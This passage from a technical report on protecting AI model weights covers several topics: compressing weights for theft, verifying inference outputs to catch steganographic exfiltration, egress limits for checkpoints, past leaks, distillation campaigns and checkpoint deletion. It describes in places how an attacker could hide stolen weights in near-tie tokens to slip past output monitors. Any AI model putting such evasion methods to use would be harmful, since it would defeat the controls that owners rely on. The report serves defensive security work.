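| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 48.5% |

The paper's headline claim of at least 16-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, where the reduction is about 14-fold. That difference is minor, since stealing the 405-billion-weight model would take 13 hours instead of 11. The larger model's results matter more, because it lost 5 points at 5-fold compression and 22 points, about half of its lead over guessing, at 11-fold. At 3 bits per weight, the new method did no better than an existing one designed for efficient use.

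The comparison may be unfair to the larger model, which got only 50 million tokens of repair training, while the smaller one got a billion. A well-equipped thief could use far more than either. But nobody has shown 16-fold compression with little loss on a model of even 7 billion weights, and the theft calculation assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than any row in the table.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. Its 70 billion weights would then fit in less than 1 GB. With the same compression, sending out the 405-billion-weight model under the 10-megabit-per-second limit would take a little over an hour.

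The evidence for the 160-fold figure is weak. The researchers measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and lacked the resources to test what the compressed 70-billion-weight model could still do. The average error can be low even if the few weights that matter most are damaged, or simply because the weights themselves are small numbers. If weights were independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, information theory implies that any method using 0.1 bits per weight would leave an average squared error of at least 87 percent of their variance, nearly as much as replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure that compression can exploit, but it would take a test of the model's abilities to show that there is enough of it.

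When planning, a company could reasonably treat 4-fold compression as certain, since developers already run models at 4 bits per weight. It could treat 10- to 16-fold compression as possible, a range that includes RAND's advice to assume a tenth of the stored size.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. Extra training increased the compressed size by 3 to 10 percent, which would add at most about an hour to the theft in the 11-hour example. They also tested an idea that Greenblatt had recommended, which is to periodically rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form. Brown and colleagues reversed the rearrangement easily for a single layer but found it much harder for a whole model. They were most optimistic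 about forensic watermarks, which can help identify stolen weights later but don't slow down the theft.

### Checking the model's answers

A thief who hides weights in ordinary answers has to change some of the words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses those changes to detect the theft. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed. A trusted server that has the seed can process the same prompt and answer and compute which tokens the model should have picked. Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

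The match is never perfect because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied. A thief can hide data in these near-ties, so the check reduces the hidden traffic but doesn't eliminate it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the researchers report that less than 0.5 percent of the information sent could carry stolen data, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. The 0.5 percent is a share of the traffic, not of the weights, so a thief could still get the whole model eventually.

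Two numbers in the paper need correcting or clarifying. In its example of a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the paper concludes that the check extends a theft from about one day to more than 200. This is right only if "Gb" means gigabytes. At 1,000 gigabits a day, which is 125 GB, the theft would take eight days without the check. The paper also gives the false alarm rate as below one in 100 in one place and one in 10,000 in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, a billion honest tokens would set off up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second.

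A 200-fold slowdown is still considerable. If it held for the 405-billion-weight model behind a limit of 10 megabits per second, stealing the weights after compressing them 16-fold would take 94 days instead of 11 hours.

False alarms are the subject of Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Any alarm with a small chance of going off by mistake will do so sooner or later if it runs long enough. Their method therefore gathers evidence over many responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

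$$1+\lambda\,(A-q)$$

where *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and *λ* determines how much a single response counts. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the system runs. Allowing the same again for a mistaken estimate of *q*, the total chance of a false alarm is 1 percent.

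Between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence that a response is dishonest. The method counts mismatches more heavily when the expected token scored far above the alternatives, because rounding rarely causes those.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models with sequences of 250 responses. When the attacker didn't know the seed, their method detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. An alarm based on the 2025 paper's rule for single tokens missed all of these attacks and went off on every honest sequence. But that paper hadn't specified how to combine tokens over time, so they had to choose a rule for it.

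An attacker who does know the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties. Against this attacker, the method detected every attack on Qwen3-32B that hid 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. Its guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to estimate *q*.

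The researchers suggest that such low rates could slow the theft of a whole model enough to protect it, but that depends on how much text the attacker controls. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the 405-billion-weight model, compressed 16-fold, would take about 13 trillion tokens. One reader of Rinberg's post estimated that Google's models produced about 100 trillion tokens of output a month in mid-2025. At that rate, they would produce 13 trillion in about four days. To use all of that output, an attacker would need to control nearly every server, and the monitor would have far more than 250 responses to examine. An attacker who controlled one server in a hundred would need more than a year.

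In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company had also begun signing all internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. It gave no figures for how much hidden data the prototype would detect.

### Why checkpoints don't fit through the limit

A server that answers customers sends out text, which is small. A training cluster sends out checkpoints, which contain the very data that the limit is supposed to hold back. With one-minute pauses, the best interval for Llama 3 was 19 minutes between saves. If every 5.67 TB checkpoint went to storage outside the boundary, the average traffic would be

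$$\frac{5.67\times10^{12}\times 8\ \text{bits}}{19\times 60\ \text{seconds}}\approx 40\ \text{gigabits per second}$$

This is 4,000 times the 10-megabit limit. At that limit, saving a single checkpoint would take almost as long as the 54 days of training that Meta documented.

The company could raise the limit to let its checkpoints through, but a thief could then use the same bandwidth.

| Checkpoints that cross the boundary | Limit needed | Time to steal 0.81 TB of weights | Time if compressed 16-fold |
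|---|---|---|---|
| One every 19 minutes | 40 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 10 seconds |
| One every 30 minutes | 25 gigabits per second | 4.3 minutes | 16 seconds |
| One a day | 525 megabits per second | 3.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| One a week | 75 megabits per second | 24 hours | 1.5 hours |

Even if only one backup a week crosses the boundary, a thief needs only a day to steal the weights. The limit therefore protects the weights only if checkpoint storage and every system that reads from it are inside the boundary. If an evaluation team outside the boundary needs a copy, the company has to make an exception, and the limit no longer protects that copy.

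Cloud storage can make it hard to tell where the boundary runs. A storage bucket is accessed over the cloud provider's network, so someone with stolen credentials could download a checkpoint directly from the bucket without the data passing through the training cluster's outbound connection, where the company measures traffic. The provider's automatic copies to a second region also bypass that connection. Other controls have to cover these transfers. In addition to the block on storing weights outside the perimeter, Anthropic's February report lists a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

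Checking the model's answers doesn't help against theft of a stored checkpoint, because copying a file produces no tokens to check. Brown and colleagues' calculation leaves out theft from storage, since their attacker starts on a server that answers customers. A thief who can reach a poorly protected checkpoint bucket has no reason to spend months hiding data in chatbot conversations.

### Letting checkpoints through without opening the door

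One answer is to set different limits for different destinations. Greenblatt suggested an inner data center with the weights, an intermediate one for approved researchers, and an outer one that deals with customers, with a limit at each step outward. Checkpoint storage can be part of the innermost zone, so that its connection to the GPUs runs at full speed while the strict limit applies to everything that leaves the zone. Any system on the fast connection that can pass the data on must have a strict limit of its own.

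Connections that carry data in only one direction could reduce the risk further. Greenblatt raised the possibility of cables that can physically only bring data in, but did not know how easy they would be to build. Letting the training machines upload checkpoints but not read them back, as in the arrangement where restores need separate approval, has a similar effect. However, an intruder on those machines could still take the current weights from GPU memory.

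Another approach is to count the total volume of outgoing data. Greenblatt proposed attaching several independent monitors to the outgoing cable, some built on different hardware so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all. Counting works well when legitimate traffic is small. But a training run that saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes writes about 430 TB a day. A stolen set of 16-bit weights would equal 0.2 percent of that, and a set compressed 16-fold about 0.01 percent. A monitor that only flagged unusual peaks would miss either one.

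Checkpoints suit this kind of accounting because their size is predictable. The company knows the number and size of the shards each save should contain, so it can compare the data arriving in storage with the expected files and investigate anything that doesn't match. Systems that save only what has changed, like the one by Peng and colleagues, make this harder because their file sizes vary from one save to the next. Matching sizes also can't detect an intruder who replaces the contents of an expected file, so the storage system would need to check signatures as well.

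Greenblatt's most useful suggestion for checkpoints may be to train the model at a separate site, with even stricter outbound limits than the sites that serve customers. A training site has no customers to answer, so if storage, evaluation and further training all happen inside, it needs to send out little more than logs, test results and remote administration traffic. At 100 kilobits per second, weights compressed 16-fold would take 47 days to leave. Someone can carry the finished model to the serving site on a drive. To guard against an attacker who takes over the machine that enforces the limit, the company can use cables that physically cannot carry more data. The SL5 standard also calls for limits enforced by hardware.

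Researchers would have to do more of their work inside such a site, and a fire there could destroy every checkpoint unless the company kept a copy elsewhere. Sending only the 16-bit weights to another site once a week would take 10.7 megabits per second, more than the limit in the earlier example, so the company would probably have to transport encrypted drives instead.

Anthropic has said that its egress limits help it prepare for possibly keeping weights on isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments, though without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its staff. It also planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

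## Leaked and transferred copies: LLaMA, Miqu, a Microsoft storage link and o3 at Los Alamos

An outbound data limit protects only the weights that stay behind it, and a company has to send some copies elsewhere for people to use the model. It turns one checkpoint into smaller versions and distributes them to research teams, regional data centers, cloud partners and occasionally a government. In two well-known language model leaks, LLaMA and Miqu, the files came from copies the developers had given to outsiders. There is no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a checkpoint from a leading AI company's own systems, though a thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

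### How one checkpoint becomes forty copies

A raw checkpoint is inconvenient to use, so the developers first export it. They drop the optimizer state and the master copy, join the shards, and save the working weights in a format that ordinary software can load. For the 405-billion-weight model, this shrinks the checkpoint from 5.67 TB to 0.81 TB. They then usually quantize the model, which means rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. At 8 bits, the model is 0.41 TB.

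Evaluation teams test the exported model, and fine-tuning teams train it further. Each version the fine-tuning teams save is another complete model, unless they save only an adapter, a small file of changes that is useless without the original weights. Each region that serves customers usually needs its own copy, because fetching hundreds of gigabytes from another continent would delay every new server. If cloud companies also sell access to the model, their data centers need copies too.

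Companies don't publish lists of these copies, so the numbers of teams and regions below are invented. The count assumes that outside evaluators use the model over the internet and get no files, and that each serving region stores one 8-bit version.

| Purpose | Version | Copies | Separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint and one backup | Full | 2 | 2 |
| Central store of exports | One each at 16, 8 and 4 bits | 3 | 1 |
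| Two evaluation teams | 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| Three fine-tuning teams, starting copies | 16-bit | 3 | 3 |
| Five saved results from each fine-tuning team | 16-bit | 15 | The same 3 |
| The company's own serving regions | 8-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Two cloud partners with five regions each | 8-bit | 10 | 10 |
| One government installation | 8-bit | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 23 |

Any of the 40 copies is enough to run the model, but only the first two contain what is needed to resume training. The 40 copies together take up about 35 TB, six times the size of the original checkpoint. Other organizations control 11 of the 23 places, and the developer neither hires nor supervises their staff.

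The table leaves out copies in GPU memory. The 8-bit version fits on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs, so 1,000 such servers would hold 1,000 running copies.

The company could quite easily cut the number of copies from 40 to 23 by having the fine-tuning teams save only adapters and the evaluation teams read from the central store. But the number of places holding copies would fall only from 23 to 21, and that number matters more for the risk of theft. To reduce it much further, the company would have to serve customers from fewer regions or through fewer partners.

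A separate service doesn't always mean a separate copy of the weights. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes how the US nuclear weapons laboratory set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. An arrangement like this can keep each customer's questions separate while the cloud company runs many customers' instances from the same stored weights. Counting customers would therefore give the wrong number of copies, and perhaps only the cloud company knows how many there are.

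### Files given to outsiders: LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used language model, in February 2023. CyberScoop reported at the time that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. According to The Verge (2023), someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on March 3, one week after Meta began taking requests for access. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with one another, so Meta could not have stopped the downloads by having the files removed from a single server.

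The leaked copy most likely came from an approved researcher or someone a researcher had shared it with. Meta controlled who received the files but had no technical way to stop recipients from copying them. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 GB at 16 bits each and fit on an inexpensive portable drive. Nobody needed to break into Meta's systems, and there is no sign that anyone touched the main copy.

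The leak was easy to discover. CyberScoop reported that someone filed a request in Meta's public code repository asking the company to add the torrent link. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company aims to share such models with researchers so they can help evaluate them.

The risk adds up across approved researchers as it does across trusted employees. If each of 1,000 researchers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent.

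The French company Mistral had a similar experience with a much smaller group. Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*, reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face around January 28, 2024. An anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Some people guessed that the model was Mistral's, and some suspected the company of leaking it deliberately.

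Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that Miqu was a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, leaked by "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers." Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly."

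The copy was out of date and compressed, but it still performed well. The Decoder describes early community tests in which Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly available model, on most tasks. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that the company hadn't released for download. The tests were informal, so the exact ranking may not mean much, but they suggest that a company shouldn't give a copy weaker protection just because it is quantized or a newer model exists. Quantization also makes a copy easier to leak, since 70 billion weights take up only 35 GB at 4 bits.

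Mistral relied mainly on its customers' good behavior, since a watermark can only help trace a leak afterward. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had identified the source. As with LLaMA, the leak became known because the leaker published the files, and it didn't involve Mistral's main copy.

### A link that opened a whole storage account

For almost three years, a public link gave anyone who found it access to 38 TB of private data from Microsoft's AI researchers. The researchers had posted the link on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft AI Researchers Accidentally Exposed Big Cache of Data* (2023), the link was meant to let people download AI models from cloud storage, but it granted permissions on the entire storage account.

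The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the web address use it without a password. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, explains in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that such a link can be limited to particular files, but this one wasn't. The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

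The reported contents didn't include the weights of any secret model. But 38 TB is enough to hold 47 exports of the 405-billion-weight model, and the same mistake in an account that held checkpoints would have exposed all of them at once. Passwords and keys from a researcher's workstation can also open other systems where weights may be stored, though a Microsoft spokesperson told The Record that no other internal services had been at risk and no customer data had leaked.

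The link also gave visitors "full control," according to Best of AI's summary of Wiz's post, so they could delete or overwrite files as well as read them. Someone could have replaced one of the public models with an altered version. If the model was in a format such as pickle, the altered file could have run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded it.

LLaMA and Miqu leaked from copies that had already left the companies that made them, while the Microsoft link gave access to the original files in an internal account. Microsoft hasn't reported that anyone tampered with them. According to Paganini (2023), the exposure began in July 2020, and Wiz found it while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz notified Microsoft on June 22, 2023.

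An inventory of files wouldn't have caught the problem, because nobody had made an extra copy. An inventory of links would have been hard to compile. A user's own computer can create this kind of link by signing it with the storage account's key, so Azure doesn't keep a list of them. To cancel a link, the owner normally has to replace the key, which also breaks every other link signed with it. A company can avoid the problem by turning off this type of link for any account that holds weights.

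### Weights in locked briefcases

OpenAI took far more care with a copy it sent to the US government. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), by the journalist Joshua Keating, reports that OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

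Carrying the weights by hand kept them off the internet during the transfer, so a hacker had no connection to intercept and OpenAI didn't have to loosen any outbound data limit. The remaining danger was that someone could steal or secretly copy the drives on the way. Encrypting the drives and sending the key separately would largely remove that danger, but neither Keating nor the laboratory mentions whether OpenAI did so.

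Venado wasn't yet on a classified network when the weights arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), published in June, still describes the move to a classified network as a future step. At the end of August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the move had taken place and that o3 was running on the machine. People often describe the machine as air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks. That is roughly right, since Keating writes that the laboratory's computers form a closed system without access to the wider internet.

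Venado also serves many scientists at Los Alamos, Sandia in Albuquerque and Lawrence Livermore near San Francisco, so at least some of them presumably reach it over government networks. They type questions from their desktop computers much as ChatGPT users do, which doesn't require permission to read the weights. Los Alamos's system administrators probably could read the weights, so OpenAI has to trust another organization's staff.

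Keating reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of research projects, which was a major reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one of them for less classified work.

There is no public sign that anyone stole this copy or interfered with OpenAI's own. The copy probably added little to the overall risk of theft, because OpenAI was already serving o3 to the public from internet-connected machines, which would have been easier to attack. If the developer had never released the model, the government's copy might be one of very few outside the company, and protecting it would matter much more. A copy on an isolated machine is also harder for the developer to check on or delete once a newer model has replaced it.

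### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In the most serious insider case to reach a verdict in this period, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* (Underhill, 2026) describes the theft of thousands of confidential AI documents, which prosecutors said Ding used to support a startup based in China. The documents concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centers and didn't contain a model's weights.

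The Justice Department charged Ding with seven counts of espionage and seven of theft, one of each for every category of trade secret. Each espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years and each theft count 10 years, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Limits on outbound data would hardly have slowed the theft of such small files.

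In a second incident, outsiders used a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group without permission had gained access and had used the model continuously since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

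Nobody reported that the group had taken any weights, which limits the damage. Anthropic can close the accounts of people who use its servers without permission and examine what they asked for, but it could do neither if they had the weights.

The only public claim to have taken an unfinished checkpoint from a leading company is unproven and disputed. On a Hugging Face page called *numbat*, burner22 describes a file as "pulled mid-pretraining" from an Anthropic training run. The page lists 772 shards totaling about 7.7 TB but provides only the first, which would be about 0.13 percent of the model. That is too little to run, so nobody can compare the model's answers with Claude's.

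The page also lists an excerpt from a training log and a file describing the checkpoint, but an impostor could write both. The claimed size roughly fits 14 trillion weights at 4 bits each, but an impostor could have calculated that too. The model's supposed codename could have been copied from leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where burner22 says it had already appeared. A convincing test would require the whole model, or confirmation from Anthropic. Even a genuine shard would not show that the uploader had the other 771.

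### Copying a model through its answers

US security agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale through distillation, which doesn't involve taking files. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, beginning by late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

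The method is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher." The technique is common and often legitimate. The agencies object to how these companies obtained the answers, which they say broke the American companies' terms of use. Many requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations," which hide customers' locations. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

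A thief with the weights would have the complete model immediately, whereas a distiller gets only text and still has to train a model on it. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 GB at four bytes each, compared with 810 GB for the 16-bit weights of the 405-billion-weight model. The model trained on that text may lack abilities that the distiller's questions didn't cover, and Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given distillation campaign improves it.

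Some details in the advisory can't be right. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. R1 first came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek may have used the newer ones for later versions, but the advisory doesn't make that distinction. These errors make the list a poor guide to which models were used to train which, but they don't undermine the general accusation.

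To defend against distillation, the agencies recommend watching for accounts that use a model far more than their subscriptions would suggest, subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information among companies. Encrypting checkpoints or deleting old ones wouldn't help, because distillers use the answers that companies intentionally send to users.

The six companies behind the campaigns probably didn't have the weights of the models they were distilling at the time. A company with a model's weights could generate as many answers as it wanted on its own machines, and wouldn't need to buy them through resellers. This is little evidence of whether a government had the weights, since an intelligence service might not share a stolen model with private companies.

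### Why the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence

Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Meta and Mistral learned of their leaks because someone published the files. A thief who wanted to use a model privately wouldn't publish it, so the company would have to detect the copying. Microsoft's storage link went unnoticed for a long time, and other people could have found it by scanning the internet, as Wiz did.

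Even when a company discovers a theft, the public may not hear about it for a long time. Ding took Google's documents between about May 2022 and April 2023, but he was not indicted until March 2024. A company may also keep quiet to protect its reputation or because investigators ask it to.

How much silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that a theft would have become public. Let *p* be the probability of a theft before considering the silence, and *d* the probability that the public would know about it by now. If there has been no report, the probability of a theft becomes

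$$P=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

Suppose *p* is 10 percent. Amateurs often publish or boast about what they take, so *d* might be 90 percent for them, and silence would lower the probability to about 1 percent. A state's intelligence service would try to hide the theft. If *d* is 10 percent for it, silence would lower the probability only to 9.1 percent. These inputs are guesses, but silence is always weaker evidence against theft by those who are better at hiding it.

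A company can get better evidence from its own records. If it logs every read of a copy and can account for each one, an undetected theft is less likely, as long as an intruder can't alter the logs. In the example with 40 copies, the company could do this itself in only 12 of the 23 places. For the other 11, it would depend on the logs of its cloud partners and the government.

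## Deleting old checkpoints and proving that they are gone

A company that can account for every copy of an old checkpoint can delete them all so that none can be stolen. But a delete command often hides a file long before the storage system removes the data. By default, Google Cloud keeps deleted files recoverable for a week, and Amazon's S3 storage service can keep them indefinitely if version history is on. Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, even copies the company has forgotten, but has no effect on copies that someone has already decrypted.

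### What training software deletes by itself

A training run that lasts a million steps and saves a checkpoint every 250 steps writes 4,000 checkpoints. Most training software can delete old ones during the run if configured to. The Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit. With a limit of three, it deletes the oldest checkpoint each time it saves a fourth. It can also exempt the checkpoint with the best test score from deletion. Google's Orbax library can keep the latest few checkpoints as well as every checkpoint whose step number is a multiple of a chosen number.

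| Rule | Checkpoints left at the end | Storage at 5.67 TB each |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4,000 | 22.7 PB |
| Latest three | 3 | 17 TB |
| Latest three and the best one | 3 or 4 | 17 to 23 TB |
| Latest three and every 10,000th step | 102 | 578 TB |

If the team kept every 100,000th step instead of every 10,000th, it would end up with 12 checkpoints instead of 102.

These rules work only while the job is running, and only in the folder it writes to. If the team starts again in a new folder, the old run's last three checkpoints stay in the old one. The rules also don't cover copies made by other tools, such as those left behind by multi-tier systems like TierCheck.

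### From the delete command to actual removal

The software deletes the checkpoint from step 40,250, for example, once three newer ones exist. If that checkpoint is in a Google Cloud bucket, deleting it first puts it in a "soft-deleted" state. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* says that this feature is on by default for every bucket that supports it, with a retention period of seven days. During that time, the owner can restore the file, but nobody can remove it permanently. Overwriting the file with zeros doesn't help, because Google keeps the overwritten version too. The owner can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or turn the feature off by setting the period to zero.

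A job that uploads a checkpoint every 30 minutes and immediately deletes the previous one can have up to 336 deleted checkpoints, or 1.9 PB, in its bucket, although it appears to keep only one. With the 90-day setting, every checkpoint from a 54-day run would still be recoverable on the last day. Restoring a file creates a new copy in the same bucket, so a company may catch a thief by watching for unexpected restores.

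Such a delay can be introduced without the company changing anything. When Google introduced soft delete, it turned the feature on for all existing buckets, according to Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies. Instaclustr switched it off because its backups already expired on a schedule and Google had begun charging for soft-deleted data.

If an Amazon S3 bucket keeps version history, an ordinary delete request only adds a "delete marker," according to AWS's support pages. The checkpoint disappears from the normal file list, but the data remains as an older version. Automatic expiry has the same result. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that a rule that expires the current version makes it "noncurrent." To remove the data, the owner must either name the exact version in the delete request or add another rule that permanently deletes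 noncurrent versions. Otherwise, the checkpoint from step 40,250 stays in the bucket for as long as the bucket exists.

Interrupted uploads are also easy to miss. S3 receives large files in parts, and if an upload stops before it finishes, the parts that arrived stay in storage but don't appear in the normal file list. They remain until a person or a clean-up rule cancels the upload.

Whether a deletion reaches a mirror copy depends on the product and its settings. MinIO is storage software that companies can run on their own servers. According to Pigsty's *Object Deletion*, a copy of MinIO's documentation, MinIO repeats every deletion at all sites when whole sites mirror one another, and can do the same between individual buckets. S3, by contrast, keeps the mirror's copy when someone deletes a particular version from the original bucket, so that one bad command can't destroy both.

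Deletion delays in different layers can also add up. Actian's *Data Storage and Retention* describes a cloud database that marks deleted data for removal and physically removes it at least 35 days later. The underlying storage service can then restore it for another seven days. Data deleted on March 1 might therefore not be gone until April 12.

### When nobody is allowed to delete

Companies accept these delays because they protect against attackers who delete files. Ransomware gangs often destroy a victim's backups before they demand money, and a company that lost every checkpoint of a three-month run would lose three months of computing. The usual defense is a write-once lock. In the strictest mode of S3's version, even the account's owner cannot delete a locked file before the lock expires.

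A lock doesn't stop a thief from reading a checkpoint, and it prevents the company from deleting it. If a bucket locks everything for 30 days and receives a checkpoint every half hour, it will hold 1,440 locked checkpoints, or 8.2 PB, which is far more than recovery requires. Locking one checkpoint a day for a week protects against ransomware with seven copies and 40 TB, and it also covers the slow investigations of silent data corruption that came up in Meta's training runs. The company would lose up to a day of training in an attack, but that seems a reasonable trade for having 1,433 fewer copies to guard.

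Encryption reduces the conflict further. If each checkpoint is encrypted with its own key, the company can make an old checkpoint unreadable by destroying its key. But an attacker who destroys keys can do as much damage as one who deletes files, so the company has to protect the keys against both theft and destruction, for example by requiring two people to approve each destruction. This is still easier than protecting petabytes of files, since a key is only 32 bytes long.

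### What the US guidance recommends

The main US guidance on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from NIST, the government's standards agency. Its second revision, published on September 26, 2025, replaced a 2014 version. The new version expands the guidance on cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key, and clarifies when a company may rely on keys held outside the storage device.

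In the public draft from July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) distinguish three methods according to how hard someone would have to work to get the data back:

| Method | What it involves | What it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting through the normal commands, or a factory reset | Simple recovery through the device's normal interface |
| Purge | Special erase commands, cryptographic erasure, or sometimes a strong magnetic field | The best laboratory techniques, with the device often still usable |
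| Destroy | Melting, burning or otherwise ruining the device | The best laboratory techniques |

Overwriting is least reliable on flash drives. These drives have spare cells that the computer can't address, and they move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. Old data may survive in the other 124 GB. The unreachable space on two such drives could hold a complete 4-bit copy of the 405-billion-weight model, which takes up about 200 GB.

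A company that rents cloud storage can't destroy the drives, and usually doesn't know which ones hold its files. Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erasure may therefore be the only workable option. It typically takes a fraction of a second, regardless of how much data there is. They say the company must have encrypted all the data before storing it, and must destroy every copy of the key. They advise against relying on the method if keys have been backed up or left with a third party, unless the company is highly confident about how and where those copies were kept. BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, lists the same concerns in its summary of the final version of their document.

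### One key per checkpoint

Checkpoint encryption usually uses two layers of keys. The storage software encrypts the checkpoint with a data key, then sends the data key to a central key service, which encrypts it with a wrapping key. The software stores the encrypted data key next to the files. To load the checkpoint, a machine sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts it and sends it back.

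To erase a checkpoint, the company has to destroy the wrapping key, which normally never leaves the key service. Deleting the encrypted data key from the main bucket would achieve little, because each backup and mirror has its own copy, which the key service would still decrypt. The company also needs a different wrapping key for each checkpoint it may want to erase separately, or erasing the one from step 40,250 would mean losing others too.

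If the company properly destroys every copy of a checkpoint's encryption key, a thief can only try to guess it. A billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key, and keys for stored data are often 256 bits long. But the encrypted files still exist, so the encryption has to remain unbroken for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

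How quickly a checkpoint becomes unreadable depends on both the files and the keys. Let *d* be the day on which the storage system physically removes a particular copy, and *k* the day on which the last copy of the key disappears. The copy becomes unreadable on whichever day comes first, and the checkpoint is gone when this has happened to every copy:

$$T=\max_i\,\min(d_i,\,k)$$

Suppose the company deletes the checkpoint on day 0, and that it has four encrypted copies:

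| Copy | Physical removal |
|---|---|
| Main bucket with soft delete | Day 7 |
| Backup system | Day 35 |
| Ransomware copy with a one-year lock | Day 365 |
| Second region with version history and no clean-up rule | Never |

Key services have waiting periods as well. Amazon's waits between 7 and 30 days before it destroys a key, with 30 as the default. During that time the key can't decrypt anything, but an administrator can cancel the destruction. If the company requests the destruction on day 0, the formula gives these results:

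| What happens to the key | Last readable copy disappears |
|---|---|
| The company keeps it | Never |
| The service destroys it after 30 days, and there is no other copy | Day 30 |
| The same, but a backup of the key survives for 90 days | Day 90 |
| Another checkpoint uses it too, so the company keeps it for a year | Day 365 |
| The service destroys it after 30 days, but an evaluation server has a decrypted copy of the weights | When someone deletes that copy |

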